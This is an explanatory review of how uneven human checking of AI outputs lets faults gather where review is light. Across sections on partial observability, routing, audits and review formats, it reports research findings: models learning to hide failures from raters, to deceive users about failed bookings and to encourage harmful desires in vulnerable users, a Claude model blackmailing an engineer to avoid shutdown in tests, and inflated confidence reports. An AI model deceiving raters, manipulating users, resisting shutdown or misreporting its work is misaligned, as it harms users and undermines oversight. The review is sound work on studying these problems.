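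Suppose that skipping the installation is worth 0 to the user, an open failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. A rater who sees nothing in the log, and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, values the result at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. That is much better than −5, so training on the ratings favours hiding errors, even though a hidden failure is worse for the user. With these invented numbers, the rater would prefer an open failure only if they thought a hidden one was more than 83% likely.

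Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where the same events always give raters the same view. Let J be the average true value of what a model does and J_obs the average value it appears to have. Raters overestimate some results and underestimate others. If E⁺ and E⁻ are the average sizes of these errors, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

A model that looks better to raters than the best possible model but is actually worse has a higher J_obs and a lower J. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for it, so the right side must be too. This means E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both.

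The researchers call a rise in E⁺ "deceptive inflation", because the model gets better ratings by making raters overestimate it more. They call a fall in E⁻ "overjustification" when the model does worse work to reassure raters. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Suspicious raters can cause overjustification. For example, if a successful installation normally adds nothing to the log, and the rater takes this to mean that the agent did nothing, training favours long logs that the rater would rather not read.

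Lang and colleagues also ran each of the two examples in two settings with a simulated rater. Standard training, which assumes the rater sees everything, led to the wrong action in all four cases. Training that accounted for the rater's limited view led to the best action in three, though the researchers attributed one of these to luck.

These 2024 results come from tiny artificial tasks, with no language model or human raters. They show how a partial view can reward a model for hiding failures, but not how often this happens in practice.

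### Bad behaviour towards one user in fifty

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained real language models on feedback from simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model that had already had safety training. In each round, another language model played the users and rated the answers, and the researchers trained the main model towards the highly rated ones. They prepared about 128,000 opening situations across four settings, including therapy-style chats and help with bookings.

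In the therapy setting, users described a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few rounds. After the researchers cut the share of such users to 2%, the model learned to encourage them while still giving appropriate advice to the vast majority of the others. It could tell the two groups apart by background details, such as whether the user was described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The pattern remained even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

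The harm gathered in a small part of the conversations because feedback was different there, which supports the idea that training can concentrate bad behaviour. However, the 2% rewarded the fault rather than just overlooking it, which pushed the model harder than inattentive reviewers would.

Averages can hide such a pattern. Even if the model mistreated all of these users, a measure averaged over all users would change by only 2 percentage points. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model scored about the same as before training, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

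In the booking setting, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to say the booking had gone through. When GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations and removed those it judged harmful from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognizing this as harmful.

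This nearly demonstrates the pattern in the table, where training removes the faults a checker catches and leaves the rest. But the checker was a language model, not a person, and the subtler behaviour increased instead of just persisting.

Williams and colleagues did not study real users, and they chose settings where they expected problems. They found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these models are all older and much weaker than today's. OpenAI said the GPT-4o update it withdrew flattered users in general, so that case is not evidence that training on real users' approval makes a model single out a vulnerable few.

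### Whether good behaviour carries over

The table assumes that training in one zone doesn't affect the other. If good behaviour carries over, the less-checked zone could become much safer without more review. Suppose that in each round, training on the well-checked zone also removes 40% of the faults in the less-checked one. After three rounds, the less-checked zone has about 16 faults instead of 73. It still has 95% of the remaining faults, so a zone's share of faults is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

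Researchers call this carryover "generalization". Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI describes it as the "fundamental challenge of AI alignment" in an essay that Reece (2026) quotes in *Alignment and distrust*.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It attributes this largely to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, and good behaviour failed to carry over to the tests, where the model acted on its own with software tools.

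Bad behaviour therefore remained in a setting that the safety training barely covered. The researchers suspect that the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AI systems that turn against people. They don't think the safety training taught it to behave this way.

The researchers then tried different training data on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of tests on average. They first used about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in situations much like the tests, and the rate fell only to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered a wider range of problems.

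Another set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice, worked better. It reduced misbehaviour in the tests about as much as the largest set of test-like examples, using about a 28th of the text, and it improved the audit results as well. The model had learned from giving advice in chats, but it also behaved better when it had to act for itself.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

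Correcting the faults that reviewers catch is more like training on test-like examples than teaching general principles, so it may do little to reduce faults in areas that reviewers neglect. This is an inference, since Kutasov and colleagues didn't vary how closely people checked each area.

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, in which some methods carried over and others didn't. Williams and colleagues found something similar with their small model in the therapy setting. Standard safety examples hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though they did improve the model's scores on the standard tests.

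Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests and audits cover a limited set of situations. They can measure whether good behaviour carries over to a new test, but not whether it extends to situations that no test covers.

### Faults that come out in use

People also discover faults when they use an output, as when a program crashes or a family arrives at a museum and finds it closed. This leaves fewer hidden faults, but they aren't necessarily spread more evenly. If use reveals half of the 20 faults that survived in the well-checked zone and half of the 90 in the less-checked zone, 10 and 45 remain, so the less-checked zone still has 82% of them.

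Missed faults stop being concentrated in the less-checked zone only if use reveals a larger share of them there than in the well-checked zone. For example, if reviewers miss 20 faults in the well-checked zone and 90 in the less-checked one, and use exposes half of the first group and 90% of the second, 10 and 9 remain. This may happen with commands that programmers approve without reading, since they will soon notice a missing folder, though probably not a leaked password.

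Users may also discover a problem too late to affect training. In the booking setting, users would eventually have found out that they had no ticket, but only after approving the answer. After the researchers added the screener, the model's new behaviour was harder to discover even later, because a user who decides not to travel never learns that the booking failed.

### Reviewers with different blind spots

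One reviewer may closely check an area that another neglects. If each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of catching a fault and they err independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If all five miss the same faults, the chance remains 10%.

Differences between reviewers can also make it harder for a model to learn to exploit them. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer. Training can then reward only tricks that work on raters in general. But chatbot users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a model can learn to treat different users differently.

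But reviewers often share blind spots. In the emissions experiment, most people missed the rule-breaking value. Adding more people with the same training would help much less than adding one accountant. Even a person and a machine can share blind spots. Anthropic's testers and its classifier tended to miss the same dangerous commands.

### AI-written safety research

All these objections are harder to sustain for AI safety research, because good behaviour may not carry over to it, mistakes may surface too late, and experts may share blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that if AI agents do more and more of this research, their errors will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

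The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge with systematic errors, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one. If developers train agents on people's approval of such work, the errors that reviewers don't notice remain.

In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. But if safety researchers wrongly conclude that a new model is safe, developers may release it before anyone finds the error, and the model could do serious harm.

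AI agents may also make mistakes where reviewers don't think to look. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file `scheming_test.py`. The model taking the test could infer its purpose from the name. A human researcher probably wouldn't make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it.

Reviewers can also go wrong when they combine sound studies. Suppose ten papers all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is 30%. Agents built from the same model may well share such assumptions.

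Bowkis and colleagues haven't measured where errors gather in AI-written research. As evidence that agents produce misleading work, they cite tests in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on impossible coding tasks 29% of the time. They acknowledge that many current errors of this kind are fairly easy to catch.

The argument also applies less to safety research with measurable results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and measured success with benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A persuasive write-up can't by itself improve a benchmark score, though a benchmark can also miss problems.

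When there is no such measurement, experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, experts from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

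Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was 68% when the expert was strongly confident after discussion, but that was true of only 65 of the 353 comparisons. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which an expert was strongly confident and gave clearly different scores. They estimate that other experts agree with 77% of these choices, but this figure covers only the easier cases.

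Agreement isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently has a chance a of choosing it. Two experts then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 53% implies that each expert is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% implies about 87%. If experts share blind spots, they are right less often than this, because they also agree when they make the same mistake.

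Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to find out why experts disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one expert had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second reviewer can correct such mistakes. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalize, and 21% came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. More careful reading may not settle these last two kinds of disagreement.

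A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculates that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal, and doubts that this is enough to form a considered opinion. With more time, they would probably have misread less. The experts compared plans rather than checking finished research for errors, so the study doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors. Still, the results suggest that one expert's quick approval is weak evidence of quality, and therefore a poor training signal. AI judges did worse than the experts. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the benchmark's choices 60% of the time.

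### How to measure clustering

Researchers have observed that some kinds of fault are caught far more often than others, that small models can learn to misbehave only towards simulated users who reward it, and that safety training can fail to carry over to settings it doesn't cover. Nobody has directly observed misaligned outputs from today's widely used models gathering where people look least. That pattern is an inference, and so is the claim that uneven checking would cause it.

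To test whether misaligned outputs gather where people look least, a developer could take random samples of outputs from a closely checked zone and a lightly checked one before anyone reviews them. Experts with plenty of time and a full record of the model's actions would then look for faults. If 1% of outputs were faulty in one zone and 3% in the other, the developer would need about 770 outputs from each zone for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At half an hour per output, that is about 385 hours of expert work per zone.

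The timing of the differences would help identify the cause. If faults gather only because they survive review, the zones should have similar fault rates before review and different ones afterwards. If training is responsible, the gap before review should grow from one saved version of the model to the next. If the model can detect when people check, its behaviour on the same tasks should depend on whether it expects a check.

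Even a growing gap wouldn't prove that uneven checking caused it, because lightly checked tasks may differ in other ways, such as difficulty. An experimenter could rule out those differences by training two copies of a small model on two kinds of task, A and B. Raters would check A closely and B lightly for the first copy, and do the reverse for the second. If the first copy then had more faults on B and the second had more on A, the difference in checking would have to be the cause.

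The experimenter would also need tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that only experts can judge, or research completed too recently to be in the model's training data.

Finally, the auditors would have to distinguish misaligned outputs from ordinary mistakes, and one clue is the direction of the errors. Careless slips in data analysis should make an agent's results look worse about as often as they make them look better. If nearly all the errors in the lightly checked zone make the agent's work look better, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

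## Sending people only the cases the machine is unsure of

Auditing random samples takes hundreds of hours of expert work, so companies have a reason to show people only the outputs most likely to be wrong. The AI can help identify them by estimating its own chance of error. If it labels a statement true with 80% confidence, it estimates a 20% chance that it is wrong. A company can let the AI decide the cases where this estimate is low and send people the rest.

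Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this kind of routing on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and about 65% were. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. Beside each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, made these estimates without web access.

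The researchers had calibrated these probabilities against the known answers, so about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true. Participants learned the correct answer after each verdict.

### When to leave the decision to the AI

Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true. Anyone who follows the AI answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below, and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person who has seen x gives the right verdict. To get the most accurate verdicts, a designer should automate the cases where max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x) and send the rest to a person.

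| AI's probability that the statement is true (x) | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw x, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

V(x) includes the effects of whatever people do when given the AI's estimate, such as ignoring it, searching for information or misremembering, so the designer doesn't need a theory of why they go wrong. People who weighed the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always adopt its verdict. The participants did worse than the AI whenever x was below 33% or above 69%. Their overall accuracy was 73.5%, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by following the AI every time, because they lost most of their gains on uncertain statements by doing worse on the others.

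The comparison counts all errors as equally bad and leaves out the cost of people's time. A company that would lose far more from publishing a false claim than from rejecting a true one would have to compare expected losses instead.

### Less effort and too little deference

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. This is reasonable under the formula for when a check is worthwhile, because p is close to zero in the first case and one half in the second.

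Participants deferred to the AI too little, though a manager who saw only these timings might conclude the opposite. The AI's confidence affects how long people look at a statement, but they then weigh what they find partly by how confident they are in themselves. For example, someone may spend 20 seconds on a statement the AI rates 80% likely, half-remember a different date, and mark it false.

Participants overrated their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. The gap was largest among people who hadn't used outside sources.

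Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight participants gave to each source. In a simple version of the model,

participant's odds = (AI's odds)^0.8 × (odds from the participant's own evidence)^1.6.

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, both exponents should be 1. Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true (odds of 4 to 1), while the participant's own evidence favors "false" by 3 to 1. The correct odds are 4 × 1/3, or a 57% chance that the statement is true. The participants' exponents give a 34% chance instead, so participants would overrule the AI when they should follow it.

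The researchers estimate that correcting participants' overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. They hadn't planned this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence the same way. An earlier study of radiologists found a different pattern, with exponents of 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologists' own evidence. Training people to doubt themselves might therefore help amateur fact-checkers but do little for radiologists.

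The drop in effort did much less harm. Seeing the AI's estimate made participants' own evidence noticeably less reliable only when x was below 25%, where the chance that their evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points.

### Five ways to divide the work

In the second stage, another 2,000 people judged eight statements under each of five policies. The times below are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

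| Policy | What people judged and saw | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation with disclosure | Statements with x between 33% and 69%, with the AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automation without disclosure | Statements with x between about 40% and 67%, with only the share that were true (57%) | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Three-colour signal | All statements, each marked 24%, 57% or 81% likely to be true | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
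| Full disclosure | All statements, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| No AI | All statements, with only the share that were true (65%) | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The signal has three levels, like a traffic light, but participants saw the numbers instead of colours. It worked as well as full disclosure, so people seem to get little from the finer detail of the AI's estimates.

Automation with disclosure beat full disclosure by 2.6 points and took less than half the human time. People still contributed something, because the AI alone would have scored only 73.3%. But they did about as well on the uncertain statements without seeing the AI's estimates, and the 0.2-point difference could be due to chance. V(x) is nearly flat in that range, so knowing whether x is 45% or 60% hardly helps.

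A cleverer way of combining participants' answers with the AI's estimates would have added little. The researchers' statistical model, which weighed the two against each other, reached 75.3%.

They also considered exaggerating the AI's estimates to offset participants' reluctance to follow them, for example by showing 100% whenever x was 75% or more. They calculated that accuracy would be 74.7% if people responded to the inflated figures as they had to the honest ones. Once people learned to discount the figures, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% from honest disclosure in the first stage.

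The researchers had predicted the results of all five policies from V(x), and every prediction was within 1.6 points. The largest miss was for the policy without AI, where people did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people.

Human review improves accuracy less when the AI is better. The researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web search, the model correctly classified 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Having people make every decision after seeing the model's estimate would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

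The researchers rechecked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. Labels like these make it hard to tell whether a gain of less than half a point is real.

### When the AI is confident and wrong

Routing by confidence works only if the AI's probabilities are calibrated. Even the accuracies in the table depend on calibration, because the researchers assumed the automated verdicts were right with probability max(x, 1 − x) instead of scoring each one. That was safe here because they had calibrated the probabilities on the same database. They call calibration a fairly weak requirement because a designer who has enough cases with known answers can correct the AI's scores.

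Confidence scores can be right on average but badly wrong for one kind of case. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence. It is right on 99% of 900 ordinary cases and 59% of 100 unusual ones, so it is right on 95% overall and looks perfectly calibrated. If people review only the answers the AI is less sure of, all 1,000 skip review, including 50 errors, 41 of which are in the unusual group.

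Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) give a real example in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They studied a small model's answers to computer-security questions, using a reliability score already calibrated by topic. Answers with scores of 70–80% were right 74.7% of the time, in line with their scores. But among these answers, those where the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning were right only 50.0% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the rest. Calibrating for such groups made the scores more accurate, but developers can do this only for groups they have thought to define and have labelled answers for.

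A model's errors in confidence may also depend on how hard the task is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. Models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Using such scores to choose cases for review would send people too many easy cases and too few hard ones.

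Newer models make confident errors too. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two answers. GPT-6 was at least 90% confident in 25–41% of its wrong choices, depending on the benchmark. Reviewers who saw only the cases below 90% would miss those errors.

Routing still worked well in that study when a cheap AI judge, JEV, passed its uncertain cases to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. But JEV's confidence predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, so polished writing can undermine automated routing as well as human review.

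*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) reports that some confident wrong answers may be stable under small perturbations, so asking the model again may not expose them.

A misaligned model could also report more confidence than it has. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a simulated game where it earned a fee whenever a user gave it a task. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it knew it had only a 15% chance of completing. On real maths questions, when the researchers simply asked for its confidence, 86.8% of the answers it reported at least 90% confidence in were right. In the game, the figure was 74.0%.

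The model was instructed to maximise its fees and told that its reports need not be true, so the experiment doesn't show that models inflate their confidence unprompted. It does show that a confidence score can lose much of its value once it is used to decide who does the work. If misaligned outputs came with high confidence, routing would concentrate them among the automated cases, which nobody reviews.

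Also showing people the cases the AI is confident about would only partly fix the problem, because people spend less time on those cases. People's overconfidence in their own judgment might help, though, because a habit of overruling the AI lowers accuracy when its probabilities are right but may catch some errors when they are wrong.

### Random audits of the confident cases

A company can hedge against confident errors by having people check a random share of the automated decisions. Suppose a batch contains k hidden errors, people audit each decision with probability a, and an auditor who sees an error recognises it with probability d. The chance of finding at least one error is

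1 − (1 − a × d)^k.

With a = 5%, d = 50% and k = 40, the chance is about 64%. This calculation assumes that the auditor's chances of catching different errors are independent, and it isn't from the fact-checking study.

On average, such an audit finds one of the 40 errors, so it is more useful for revealing a problem than for removing errors. Even then, it helps only if the company responds to a single error by searching for similar cases. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the company would have to audit about 14% of the decisions.

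The chance of an alarm also depends on how carefully the auditors look. If they recognised only 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, it would be 24%. Careful auditing is harder when errors are rare. In a batch of 10,000 decisions with 40 errors, about two of the roughly 500 decisions the auditors read would be faulty.

The audit is weaker still if auditors all miss the same kinds of error. Suppose d is 50% because auditors recognise every error of some kinds and none of the others, and all 40 errors are of one kind. The chance of an alarm is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.95^40), or about 44%, and auditing more cases cannot raise it above 50%.

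Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use random audits to correct the routing itself. People check every decision below a confidence threshold, plus a random share γ of those above it. The company chooses α, the share of all errors that may escape review. Each error that people find moves the threshold:

- an error in a spot check above the threshold raises it by η × (1 − γ − α) / γ;
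- an error below the threshold lowers it by η × α.

Here η sets the size of the steps. With γ at 5% and α at 10%, an error found in a spot check of a confident case raises the threshold by 17η, while an error in a case below the threshold lowers it by 0.1η. The first moves the threshold 170 times as far as the second, to make up for the confident cases that nobody checked. Over time, the share of errors that escape settles at about 10%.

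The method doesn't need calibrated confidence scores, though poor scores mean more checking. It assumes that the auditor is always right, which is equivalent to setting d to 100%. The 10% limit applies only to total errors, so most of a small class of high-confidence errors could go uncaught without the total exceeding it.

The guarantee is weak when errors are rare, as misaligned outputs may be. The share of errors that escape can differ from the target by up to (1/η + 1/γ) / n, where n is the expected number of errors. With γ at 5% and 40 expected errors, the 1/γ term alone allows a difference of 50 percentage points. For such cases, Gibbs and colleagues offer a version that limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions. But if 0.4% of decisions are faulty, a 1% limit would be met even if every error escaped.

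## Review formats that move attention

Routing and random audits determine which outputs people check. A company can also change what reviewers see beside each output, or what they must do before accepting it.

Many changes to review formats make people accept fewer outputs, whether sound or faulty, which lowers the miss rate, m, even if reviewers are no better at spotting errors. A fair test therefore also measures f, the share of sound outputs that reviewers wrongly reject. If m falls and f doesn't rise, reviewers have become better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, but if f rises too, they may only have become more suspicious.

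### Source passages and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check details that an AI had extracted from news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. A language model wrote the wrong answers, and the researchers edited them to match the right ones in format and level of detail.

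The 162 participants, all online workers in the United States, marked each of 15 answers correct or incorrect. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer without the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
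| Verdicts that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Time per correct verdict | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Wrong answers accepted (m) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (f) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. If exactly 30% of the answers are wrong, then

share accepted = 0.7 × (1 − f) + 0.3 × m,

share of right verdicts = 0.7 × (1 − f) + 0.3 × (1 − m).

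People who saw explanations missed more than twice as many errors as people with the full article, but they also rejected hardly any right answers. Researchers who study visual search separate these two effects with

d′ = z(1 − m) − z(f),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that people are guessing. Here it comes to about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations. These are rough figures, because they use group averages. But they suggest that the explanations mainly shifted people's criterion for objecting, and that the passages shifted it slightly the other way. Passages may still be the better aid where a missed error does much more damage than a needless objection.

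The explanations were also biased. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Despite its instructions, the model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. An explanation that weighs the evidence fairly might do less harm. The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the aid, so the study can't show how often people would look at it in ordinary work.

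In an unplanned analysis, the aid made no clear difference to accuracy on simple facts, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people were more accurate with the full article than with explanations. Three paragraphs can leave out something a summary depends on, and people who saw passages tended to reject too many of these longer answers.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, describes a similar contrast. In one large experiment, explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations reduced reliance on wrong ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance, but only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. In the formula for when a check is worthwhile, showing the reviewer a relevant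 passage lowers c, the effort of checking. A persuasive explanation can instead lower the reviewer's estimate of p, whether or not the answer is right.

### Showing where the AI is unsure

An AI could direct reviewers to the weak parts of an answer by marking how uncertain it is about each part. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 American graduates who didn't work in medicine. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. They could open links in the answer or search the web.

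One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw the same answers with one of these displays:

- a bar with a single score for the whole answer;
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score;
- red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

No display made people more accurate. They accepted about 52% of the wrong answers with no display, 52% with the diagram, 55% with the bar and 57% with shaded words, but these differences could be due to chance. Shading words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.

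People who saw the diagram opened links for 31.8% of the questions and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for people without a display. They searched more often when the answer was wrong (33.9%) than when it was right (15.7%), whereas people without a display showed no clear difference. The diagram may therefore have saved some needless searches while leaving people about as likely to search when the answer was wrong.

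Even so, they accepted as many wrong answers as before, possibly because a search seldom settled such hard questions. One participant reported checking everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. The displays also used the model's own estimates, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had first corrected the AI's probabilities against known answers.

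### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Designers of AI tools call such interruptions cognitive forcing. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but it misidentified the ingredient to replace in a quarter of the pictures.

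With the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, they either chose first and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary designs picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, those figures were 48% and 27%.

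Overall, though, people found the ingredient about equally often, 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with forcing. These averages imply that when the AI was right, they found it about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. Forcing reduced misses, but it probably also made people ignore some good advice. If the AI had been wrong less than a quarter of the time, forcing could have lowered overall accuracy.

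The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting. People who had no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the pictures the AI got wrong, compared with 27% for people in the forcing designs. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) similarly reports that tutors and online workers made fewer errors on the questions an AI got wrong if they hadn't seen its suggestion.

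Forcing takes time, and users don't always like it. A 30-second wait on each of 120 permission prompts would take up an hour of a programmer's day. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but their ratings of trust and willingness to use the system didn't differ significantly. People who trusted and liked a system more also did worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that picks the format its reviewers like best may let errors through.

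Judging first also doesn't help when reviewers make the same mistake as the AI. But it gives the company a record of their first judgement, which helps distinguish automation bias from confirmation bias.

Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that people relied less on wrong suggestions when they saw only part of the AI's explanation, in tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network. But *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

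In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the unstated assumptions behind the plan's steps, a second had to say how the result would change if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

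People who had looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who had answered what-if questions missed the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Participants nevertheless considered the what-if questions more helpful.

In the same paper's adjusted analysis, looking for assumptions cut the odds of an accurate verdict by more than half, compared with no questions. But in that analysis people also judged faulty drafts more accurately than sound ones, which is the reverse of the raw results, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. If they did, the adjusted analysis is evidence that looking for assumptions does help, but someone would need to check the data to confirm the error.

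### Warnings and lessons

A general warning is probably the easiest change to make, but Blanchard and colleagues found that warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one randomised trial, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice as often as students who didn't see it. In another study, people warned about AI as a source became more sceptical of it in general, but specific false claims influenced them just as much.

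A general warning raises the reviewer's estimate of p for every output without showing which ones are wrong, so reviewers who heed it may just reject more outputs. TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes two image-classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau at Paderborn University, in which the AI's advice got worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to lower it.

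Even a warning that leads to more checking may not lead to better decisions. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) had 93 people, mostly psychology students, choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs using an AI dashboard. The researchers planted three errors in the dashboard for each job. Some participants read that such systems can make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. For the first job, they opened about 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the control group.

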